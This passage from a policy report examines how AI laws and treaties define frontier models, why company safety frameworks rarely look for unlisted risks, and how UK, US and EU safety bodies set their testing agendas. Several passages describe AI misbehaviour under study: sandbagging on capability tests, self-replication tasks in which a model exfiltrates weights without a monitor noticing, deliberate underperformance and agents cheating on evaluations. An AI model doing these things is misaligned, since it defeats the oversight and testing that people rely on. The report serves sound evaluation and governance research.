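Reasoning at run time falls further outside the definition. OpenAI's o1 and later models spend extra compute on each question before answering, so a modest model can perform like a larger one if its user pays for more compute. Erben and colleagues argue that a rule on developers doesn't cover this because it happens after the model leaves the developer's hands. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a model's training compute is now a weaker guide to what a well-funded user can get from it.

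The EU has also had to decide when a business that modifies a model becomes responsible for it. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, a business that modifies a model with systemic risk becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office knew of no modification that large. Under this rule, a company could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, about as much as all of DeepSeek-R1's training, and stay below the limit.

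Any rule for counting compute also gives developers a reason to work around it. Erben and colleagues expect designs that technically comply with the definition of cumulative compute while defeating its purpose, and they think regulators will have to reassess the definition repeatedly.

### An update that the EU could make and has not

The European Commission can change its compute threshold on its own, by delegated act. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way. On paper, this removes the first condition for lock-in, that the text is hard to change.

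Pressure to update the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models built up before the rules for general-purpose models took effect. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way for companies to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

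On 14 October, the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced the outside studies it had collected to help apply the Act. In one of them, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it would pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number the AI Office could examine properly. They argued that the existing threshold would catch older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They also wanted the regulator to publish the range in which it expected the threshold to move, because training runs last two to six months and developers should know in advance which rules will apply when a run ends.

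In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). He expected tens of models to cross it within months. Legislators amended the Act that summer, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mainly describes changes to other parts, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and new prohibitions. In October, Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25. The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models, so the old threshold also helps determine which companies risk a penalty.

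Bertuzzi describes the issue as a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Politics may have added to the delay. Raising the threshold would release some companies from their duties just as enforcement began, while leaving it alone requires no decision, and Article 51(3) sets no deadline for the Commission to act. Nobody seems to have defended 10^25 on its merits. It has survived for lack of a decision, even though changing it is legally fairly easy. That makes it a better warning for treaty drafters than a threshold protected by a veto would be.

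In the United States, Congress usually writes a broad definition and an agency fills in the details by regulation. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects agencies' estimates of how long a regulation takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration puts its average at three and a half years. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would become more than a hundred times bigger in that time. Minor changes may go faster, and legislators can allow shortcuts. Frequent revision is also possible if someone has the job of doing it. For decades, officials issued weekly rules on how much of certain crops could go to market, because they couldn't predict conditions a month ahead.

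### Compute lines in draft treaties

Proposed treaties mostly set lower compute thresholds than legislators have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposals to start regulating at 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Some add further tiers; Bilge, for example, would leave all development above 10^23 to a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25, roughly the scale of GPT-4.

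Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Both thresholds are below the EU's because the EU uses its thresholds to decide which models to examine, while this agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

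The limit in a successful ban would age differently from the EU's threshold. Nobody would be training ever-larger models, so the category could not fill up in the way the illustration describes, but more efficient algorithms would still erode the limit. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would, after three years, produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty was signed. The limit would have to fall just to keep capabilities constant. Scher and colleagues expect models at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, which is part of why their agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. That restriction would address the cause, but inspectors would find it far harder to check than the use of chips.

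The accompanying draft text shows how much detail a treaty needs to define "training". If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* counts pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as training runs, and treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Where chips use different number formats, it takes the higher of two possible counts, which closes a loophole. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and other methods that don't change a model's parameters, so it would mostly not cover reasoning at run time.

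The draft also regulates clusters with more than 16 times the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. This threshold becomes outdated as chips improve, as the American export threshold for "high-performance computers" did in the 1990s. A note to the article says the limits should change over time, and most of the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed provide for some kind of revision.

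### Other ways to draw the line

A relative definition avoids most of the need for updates. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which in the illustration would have been 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Developers would find it harder to plan, because a rival's announcement could change their legal position, and leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. The threshold also does not account for efficiency.

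Relative definitions have a deeper weakness as safety rules, because a model leaves the category when others overtake it, even though its own abilities stay the same. A model able to help with a biological weapon might be at the frontier this year but not in two years, when many more developers can build its equivalent. Erben and colleagues reply that society may have adapted by then, for instance because other models help to defend against the danger. That is plausible for some cyberattacks, where defenders can patch software, but much less convincing for a pathogen.

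Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest a parallel with generic medicines, which the American regulator approves by comparing them with a drug it has already assessed. A generic that closely matches that drug gets a lighter review. Under a similar system for AI, a new model could pass review quickly if it resembled one that inspectors had found safe, while any model resembling a dangerous one would get attention even if it was small or released late.

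Capability tests measure something closer to what the law is meant to regulate. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), also written for the JRC, offers a method for Article 3(64). The regulator first picks a set of benchmarks (standard tests in areas such as science questions, mathematics and programming) and runs several dozen existing models through them. It then uses principal component analysis to find the few underlying factors that account for most of the differences between models, and weights the tests using those factors. A new model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score is at or above that of a chosen reference model. Testing can stop early if a model does badly on an individual benchmark, which saves money.

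The method depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as an example and left the choice to the regulator. A fixed reference model would become as outdated as a fixed compute threshold, but updating it would bring back the problem of models that stay dangerous after they fall behind the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, thresholds and reference model every six months. This would take more administrative work than amending one number, which the Commission has not yet done.

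Testing has other drawbacks. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so tests can't provide the early warning that a compute figure does. The preamble to the EU AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Developers might also train a model to underperform on the tests, a practice called sandbagging. And a set of general tests would rank models by overall ability, so it might miss one that is mediocre at most things but excellent at designing toxins.

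A cost threshold looks simpler but ages in the same way. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP of compute costs about $7 million and that compute per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year. A fixed sum would therefore buy roughly two and a half times as much compute after three years, while the largest training runs grew at least sixtyfold.

Rules could also apply to companies instead of models. A company's revenue does not change when it alters its training method, and moving capability from a large model into a small one would not exempt it. The American $500 million revenue test partly takes this approach, since it selects among developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. Used alone, it would reliably cover the established laboratories but miss a new company with billions from investors and few customers. Like every test based on size, it would also miss the small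 laboratory with the protein model from the start of this report. Maldonado, who wants Congress to commission a regularly updated definition based on capability, treats revenue as part of the existing patchwork and not as a solution.

Another JRC study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. Some harms, such as those from a biased model, become serious through wide use. A test of reach would be the most likely to identify the model behind the hypothetical banking crash, or a companion chatbot with millions of users and no frontier abilities, but only after the model had spread.

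### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds say that critics expect too much of them, since a first filter of the kind Heim and Koessler recommend can be crude if a better test follows. Erben and colleagues make this argument in reply to the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who had objected that small models often outperform larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis, and that fixed thresholds soon become obsolete. They concede much of this, but reply that regulators can revise the threshold and that the Commission can designate a risky small model separately under Article 51(1)(b).

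The reply works well for ordinary models above the threshold. Quinn Emanuel explains that a company can rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by showing that its model either lacks high-impact capabilities or has them but poses no systemic risk. An outdated threshold then creates paperwork for these companies and takes up time that the AI Office could have spent on stronger models.

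Models below the threshold are harder to identify because their developers have no duty to notify anyone. The Commission would have to notice such a model itself or hear about it from its panel of independent scientists. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to catch developers who under-report. The same comparison would also identify unusually efficient models from honest developers.

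American state laws, as Maldonado describes them, make the compute threshold part of the definition, so a model below 10^26 is not a frontier model however capable it is. Another obstacle to copying the EU's arrangement in a treaty is that the Commission can designate a company's model over its objections, and few governments would let an international body do the same to their leading laboratory based on a disputed judgement about capability. Some proposals accept that difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues report that Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors would set no numerical threshold and would reserve development above a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint international laboratory. Somebody would still have to judge, before a model was built, whether it would exceed that level.

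## Do company safety frameworks look beyond the listed risks?

Legal definitions determine which models a company must test, but the company still has to decide which risks to test for. It publishes those decisions in a safety framework, which describes how it identifies and limits severe risks from its models. Most frameworks name two to four risks, nearly all from the list that governments have used since 2023. Hardly any frameworks commit the developer to looking for other risks.

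### How a name becomes a test programme

Once a company lists cyber offence as a risk, its staff start with a threat model, which describes a plausible route from an AI model's abilities to serious harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Meta in which an AI model breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish and steals the company's secrets or holds them to ransom. Meta links this scenario to whether a model can solve complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional, which testers can measure.

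Researchers then write the exercises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes 17 difficult new scenarios for testing autonomous cyberattack. Such a benchmark produces a score, so the company can set a threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, suggests one in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the EU Code. A model reaches this threshold if it succeeds half the time at offensive cyber tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. The company must then protect the model better against theft and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. The company also reports the results to the regulator and keeps a qualified team to test the next model.

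If an employee suspects an unlisted risk, such as junior doctors becoming worse at diagnosis after relying on an AI assistant for months, there is no scenario or benchmark to test it, no score to report, and nobody whose job is to follow it up. Adding it to the list would also take a lot of work, because the company would have to devise a way to measure a vague risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the EU Code's rule that a company must define measurable tiers of danger for every systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

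Listing a risk does not guarantee good tests for it. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers compared developers' reports with standard criteria for chemical and biological testing and found that none of the reports met them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that testers usually stop once a model produces harmful text, without checking whether anyone could use it. They also rarely check what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. But researchers can find and correct these faults only because the tests exist.

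### Ten months of testing

An invented example illustrates how much harm a narrow testing programme can leave undetected. Suppose a model has two hidden dangers, each of which would do 100 points of harm, and only one is on the list. A month of testing for the listed danger finds it with probability 0.5, because good tests for it exist, while a month of testing for the unlisted one finds it with probability 0.1. After n months spent on a danger, the probability of having found it is 1 − 0.5^n if it is listed and 1 − 0.9^n if it is not. Multiplying each danger's probability by 100 and adding the results gives the harm that the company can expect to detect.

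| Months on listed danger | Months on unlisted danger | Chance of finding the listed one | Chance of finding the unlisted one | Expected points detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Over 99% | 0% | 99.9 |
| 8 | 2 | Over 99% | 19% | 118.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 34% | 132.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 94% | 47% | 140.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 57% | 132.0 |

The first month spent on the listed danger adds 50 points of detection, the fifth about 3 and the tenth about 0.1. The first month spent on the unlisted danger adds 10. The best split of the ten months is four on the listed danger and six on the unlisted one, which gives 40.7 more points in total than spending all ten on the listed danger.

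Adding a rule that gives credit only for tests of listed risks would waste effort on repeated tests, because by the tenth month the testers have almost certainly found the listed danger already. A manager comparing individual tests would not notice the waste, since a month spent on the listed danger is five times as likely to find an undetected target as a month spent on an unlisted one.

The size of the loss depends on how well people can search for dangers that haven't been named. If the monthly chance of finding one were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best plan would be a split of six months and four, which would gain only 2.5 points over the narrow programme.

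### What SaferAI found

In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept the promise they made at Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%.

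One criterion is whether a company commits to a process for identifying unknown risks before release, such as new kinds of harm or new routes to a familiar one. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero. Amazon scored 10%, and Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 scored 7% each, for saying, in effect, that testing might reveal new dangers.

The overall scores hardly reflect this gap, because seeking unknown risks before release counts for 5% of the total and watching for new ones afterwards for another 1.25%. Like the companies, the graders put most of the weight on handling known risks.

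The study covers what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic described open-ended testing in 2022 but got no credit because its framework did not mention it. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The zeros are probably more reliable than the overall scores, because it is easier to check that a commitment is missing than to weigh 65 criteria.

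Some of the scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues' 2026 revision mentions that Anthropic had replaced its framework but keeps the score for the old one. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, dates the replacement to 24 February in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so one company gains little by holding back alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for Risk Reports with outside review, which could cover dangers the policy doesn't list.

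The Future of Life Institute's later review, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers evidence up to 3 June. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. The institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. This would make Anthropic's promises easier to check, but only for risks that already have a test.

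### What the frameworks cover

The table combines METR's list of the risks that each framework named in December 2025 with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | Named risks | Seeks unknown risks before release | Watches for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | Biological, cyber | 7% | 25% |
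| Meta | Chemical and biological, cyber | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research | 10% | 5% |
| xAI | CBRN, cyber, loss of control | 0% | 5% |
| Nvidia | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, discrimination | 7% | 5% |
| Magic | Biological, cyber, automated AI research, self-replication | 0% | 0% |
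| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | 0% | 25% |

A framework that lists many risks does not necessarily look for new ones. Google DeepMind names the most risks but scores zero for seeking others before release. Meta names only two, but it has the most detailed procedure for adding to them. It holds workshops with experts to think through new threats and promises to design tests for any they find. The bar for adding a risk is high, though, since a model must first be able to carry out a threat scenario from end to end.

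Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and all but Naver's include some form of cyber risk. Eight mention loss of control or a route to it, such as automated AI research. Only two mention manipulation, although the EU Code requires every signatory to assess it. Only Google DeepMind's framework covers all four of the risks the Code specifies.

Google DeepMind published that version in September 2025, two months after the final Code. The timing is consistent with the Code widening companies' lists but doesn't prove it. The same revision also loosened several commitments. For example, the company had previously promised to update its safety arguments through further testing, but now says it "may" update them if it thinks this is necessary.

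Other companies may be meeting the EU's requirements in separate documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main policy, which Stelling and colleagues judged the more comprehensive of the two. If this becomes common, a company's compliance documents could cover manipulation while its main policy still omits it.

METR's template shows what a company might write if it followed the Code closely. It has the same four compulsory risks and the same selection stage for others. The August 2025 version gave examples of other risks to consider, including economic security, concentration of power and animal welfare, and listed "open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviors" among its methods. When METR revised the template in November, partly to cover California's new law, it removed the examples and no longer mentioned open-ended testing in the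 summary. METR presents the template as an illustration, not an ideal, but companies in a hurry may copy it.

### Are these simply the worst risks?

Companies can argue that they test for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control because these could kill the most people or do irreversible damage. The history partly supports this. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit and long before the EU Code, so neither can have determined its contents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the same three areas as the field's consensus, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025).

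Severity doesn't seem to be the only reason companies leave risks out. Most don't explain their exclusions, though they could easily say that a risk wasn't severe enough. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining theirs, and the reasons companies do give go beyond severity. To include a risk, OpenAI and Meta also require it to be measurable and "net new", and its harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. A gradual loss of diagnostic skill among doctors would have trouble meeting any of these three criteria, however many patients it harmed. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it says research on them is methodologically immature. That may be honest, but it excludes dangers because they are poorly understood.

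The severity explanation fits loss of control less well. Some researchers consider it among the gravest risks, yet the twelve companies' median score for measures against it was 6%, the lowest in that part of the study. Companies can fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable system, whereas the computer-security industry already knows how to protect files. Even so, their plans are more detailed where methods already exist.

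Severity also can't justify testing only for the listed risks. Suppose the listed danger in the earlier example would do 1,000 points of harm and the unlisted one still 100. The best plan would then be to spend seven of the ten months on the listed danger and three on the other. Severity probably explains why companies began with the listed risks, but the cost of building a new test programme better explains why they have added so few.

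### Auditing an open search

A stronger reply is that nobody can say when an open-ended search is finished. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a named benchmark and reported the score, but not that it looked hard enough for something nobody had described. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes the same difficulty with red-teaming. Red-teaming can be open-ended and adapt to the system under test, but it can miss whole classes of risk, and researchers have questioned whether two teams would get the same results. The report adds that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low.

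The law may also discourage companies from promising to look for unknown dangers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to run a benchmark knows what it has to do, but if it promises to look for unknown dangers, any surprise could lead to a claim that its search was inadequate. Its lawyers would probably advise against making that promise.

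But auditors often can't judge the substance of the listed tests either. In the Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the yearly outside review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. An auditor could review an open search in the same way. The company could state who would search, for how many weeks and with what access to the model, then record every danger the searchers raised and why any were dropped. It might still fill the weeks with undemanding sessions, but a reviewer reading the record would have a fair chance of noticing.

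### Ways of finding unlisted risks

Techniques for finding unlisted risks exist, and at least one company used to promise to apply them. OpenAI's first framework included a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk" and described its categories as almost certainly incomplete. The version that SaferAI scored has no such workstream. Stelling and colleagues also point to published methods for open-ended red-teaming and to a review of techniques that other safety-critical industries use to find hazards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not even list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a company could start with that simpler step.

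Chin proposes describing risks by seven dimensions instead of sorting them into fixed categories:

- whether somebody intends the harm
- whether the model causes it by succeeding or by failing
- whether a human, an AI or both together cause it
- whether one AI system is involved or several
- whether the causes form a simple chain or interact
- whether the harm stays with the people involved or spreads to outsiders
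- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of another effect

Chin describes CBRN risk as intentional harm caused by a single capable model in human hands, through a direct chain of events. Changing some of these features gives a very different risk. If the harm is unintended and arises from several systems interacting, it looks much like the hypothetical market crash at the start of this report, in which every bank's copy of a model sold at once. Company testers could go through these dimensions in an afternoon and identify which possibilities their current tests don't cover.

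The seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, which is far too many to test, and most of them probably describe nothing alarming. Classifying a risk also takes judgement. Chin describes the harm from CBRN weapons as staying with those directly involved, even though a biological weapon could start an epidemic. He applies the method to six risks, including three that go beyond companies' usual tests: gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. But he took all six from existing literature, so the exercise shows that the method can describe known risks, but not whether it can discover new ones.

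There is little evidence that the other methods have discovered new risks either. Stelling and colleagues cite open-ended red-teaming as feasible but don't credit it with finding a new category. The one clear addition to the International AI Safety Report's list, AI companions, came after tens of millions of people were already using them. That favours monitoring models after release, where Meta's framework is strongest and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. However, some users will already have been harmed by the time the company notices a pattern.

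## Do codified categories set the agendas of AI safety institutes?

Companies have commercial reasons to test only for the risks in their frameworks. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, don't have those reasons because they don't sell models. Few others have the access and money to look for unlisted risks if the institutes don't.

If official lists steer public testing towards dangers that already have a name and a test, an institute's research should change soon after its government changes the list, and the named risks should get most of the tests. Britain and the United States both rewrote their institutes' remits in 2025, so these predictions can be checked.

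### London's open remit of 2023

Britain opened the first AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. DSIT, the British technology department, gave the institute's mission in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Taken literally, this would require the institute to look for dangers nobody had listed. The government promised as much at the launch, in a statement covering "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI (PublicTechnology, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*).

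According to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, the AI Safety Institute would study misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. The institute soon hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

The AI Security Institute's first published tests were narrower than its remit. Its *Fourth progress report* gives results from an exercise on publicly available models in April 2024. The exercise covered cyberattack, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems, and safeguards (the features that stop a model from helping with harmful requests). It did not cover societal impacts, although that area had a research director. At that point no minister had publicly told the institute to drop anything.

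### The renamings of 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

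Kyle maintained that little had changed. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example by running a competition to fund ways of reducing discrimination. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) described security as the priority the team had "always focussed on". That description fits the tests of April 2024 but not the launch statement, which had explicitly promised work on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether anybody still planned to deal with harms the AI Security Institute had previously promised to tackle.

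The United States followed in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The executive order of October 2023 had also named AI systems that evade human control, which Lutnick's list left out. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but only "demonstrable" ones.

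Lutnick's decision shortened the list of technical hazards but added a geopolitical one. The center was to look for "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems, a danger that none of the summit texts had listed. Neither minister needed another government's consent, so both could add or drop categories faster than the parties to a treaty could.

In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already counts as AI, so both terms cover the same systems for now. The order also gives officials 60 days to develop a possible replacement definition.

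### What the institutes measure

*Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two go well beyond the examples Kyle gave in Munich.

The table compares these domains with the American center's mandate and the EU Code of Practice, which largely determines what reaches the EU AI Office. The table also includes bias, which the UK excluded.

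| Risk | Does the UK institute run repeated, scored tests? | US center's mandate | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes, more than 80 automated tests | Named | Companies always assess it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, but the agenda withholds the details | Named | Companies always assess it |
| Loss of control | Yes, including 50 tasks on self-replication | Not named | Companies always assess it |
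| Manipulation | Yes, in studies with human participants | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems | Companies always assess it |
| Fraud and other crime | Yes, but only of whether models comply with requests | Not named | Not named, apart from examples such as abusive images |
| Overreliance, unstable markets, job losses | No, it plans to use data on adoption, interviews and case studies | Not named | "Economic security" is an example to consider |
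| Bias | No, outside the remit since February 2025 | Not named | An example to consider |

The tests differ considerably in what they can show. For cyberattack, the British institute works with the government's security experts to identify which attacks would do serious harm, then which skills a model would need to carry them out. Its automated tests get harder in steps, up to tasks that require roughly an expert's skill. Specialists then work with the model by hand, because automated tests often understate what a model can do. The institute could draw on the judgement of people the government had employed to think about cyberattack long before the institute existed.

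The tests for crime are much simpler. Officials wrote questions asking for help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and put them to various models. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that the tests measure only whether a model will answer a single typed question. A model could score badly for giving advice that criminals could have found in a library.

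The agenda describes no model test for the broad social risks, so the institute apparently has nothing it could run on a model before release to check for them. Under societal resilience, a new activity for 2025, researchers plan to follow how businesses and individuals use AI and look for large-scale harm as it develops. Their examples include people relying too heavily on AI, labour market changes that threaten economic stability, and market instability when many AI agents interact. The last is close to the hypothetical crash in which thirty countries' banks all sell at once.

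### Where the agenda goes beyond the lists

The AI Security Institute's work on societal resilience counts against the claim that official lists set the agenda, since it began in the year ministers narrowed the institute's remit. Institute staff explain that chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm and that schools are struggling with tools that undermine learning, and they warn that connected AI agents could cause instability in sectors such as finance. The government's press release included none of these among its security threats.

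The work on human influence is better established. The agenda describes a game in which one player, the detective, chats with another to work out their gender, and the other is told either to be honest or to deceive. Researchers can run the game with people and chatbots in each role to see how well a model lies and how well it reads people, without exposing anyone to a real scam. Other studies examine emotional bonds between users and AI characters. A company applying the EU Code would struggle to categorise emotional dependence, but the British institute studies it as a form of influence.

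The institute also surveyed more than a thousand people about human-like chatbots. Most British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models becoming more persuasive while people increasingly use AI to research political issues.

Diplomats had little influence on this research. The 2024 Seoul ministerial statement had already treated manipulation only as a way for models to evade oversight, but the institute kept studying how models influence the public. The research didn't influence diplomats either. In November 2026, Britain and the other signatories of the Paris Call left manipulation out of their text.

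AI Security Institute researchers also published RealityTest in June 2026, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in text and speech across five languages. No summit text treats a chatbot claiming to be human as a separate danger.

Self-replication, where a model copies itself to other computers, is a different sort of counter-example. It was on the early lists but was hard to measure. The institute began with methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. Staff broke self-replication down into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, a model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

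In its trends report, the AI Security Institute says that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sometimes underperform on purpose when researchers prompted them to. The institute had no evidence that models attempted either spontaneously, so the figures measure ability rather than inclination.

The benchmark shows that a public body can build a test for a risk that was hard to measure, given a few years and enough specialists. That weakens the simple version of the streetlight argument, in which researchers study only what is already easy to measure. It also shows that naming a risk can help get it measured. Loss of control was vague, but it was on the list and had its own staff, and they eventually produced a benchmark for it.

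### Washington and Brussels

The American center has much less freedom to work on risks outside its list. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). A director arrived in April 2026 and lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency, the standards body NIST, is now also its acting director. In August, Congress started asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

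Control of the center has also moved closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear the administration could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. The national cyber director is more likely to ask for cyber tests than for research on job losses.

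The center's publications stay fairly close to its mandate. It has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes its work with the two American developers on security flaws. The center's main page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features one exception, research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which matters for tests of every risk. The mandate also tells the center to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A treaty's drafters might want the center's advice on which risks to test for, but its staff would be under instructions to keep the rules light.

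The EU AI Office's list of risks affects what evidence it receives. Under the Code of Practice, companies do most of the testing and can drop a risk early unless it is one of the four the Code specifies. Most of the evidence the Office receives will therefore probably be about those four. The Office has legal powers over developers that the British institute lacks, and its staff can ask about other risks, but they would have to think of the question first.

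### A network for measurement

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its Asian members are Japan, South Korea and Singapore; China was not a founding member. The founding statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (ISED, 2024), published by Canada's industry department, says the members aim to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions.

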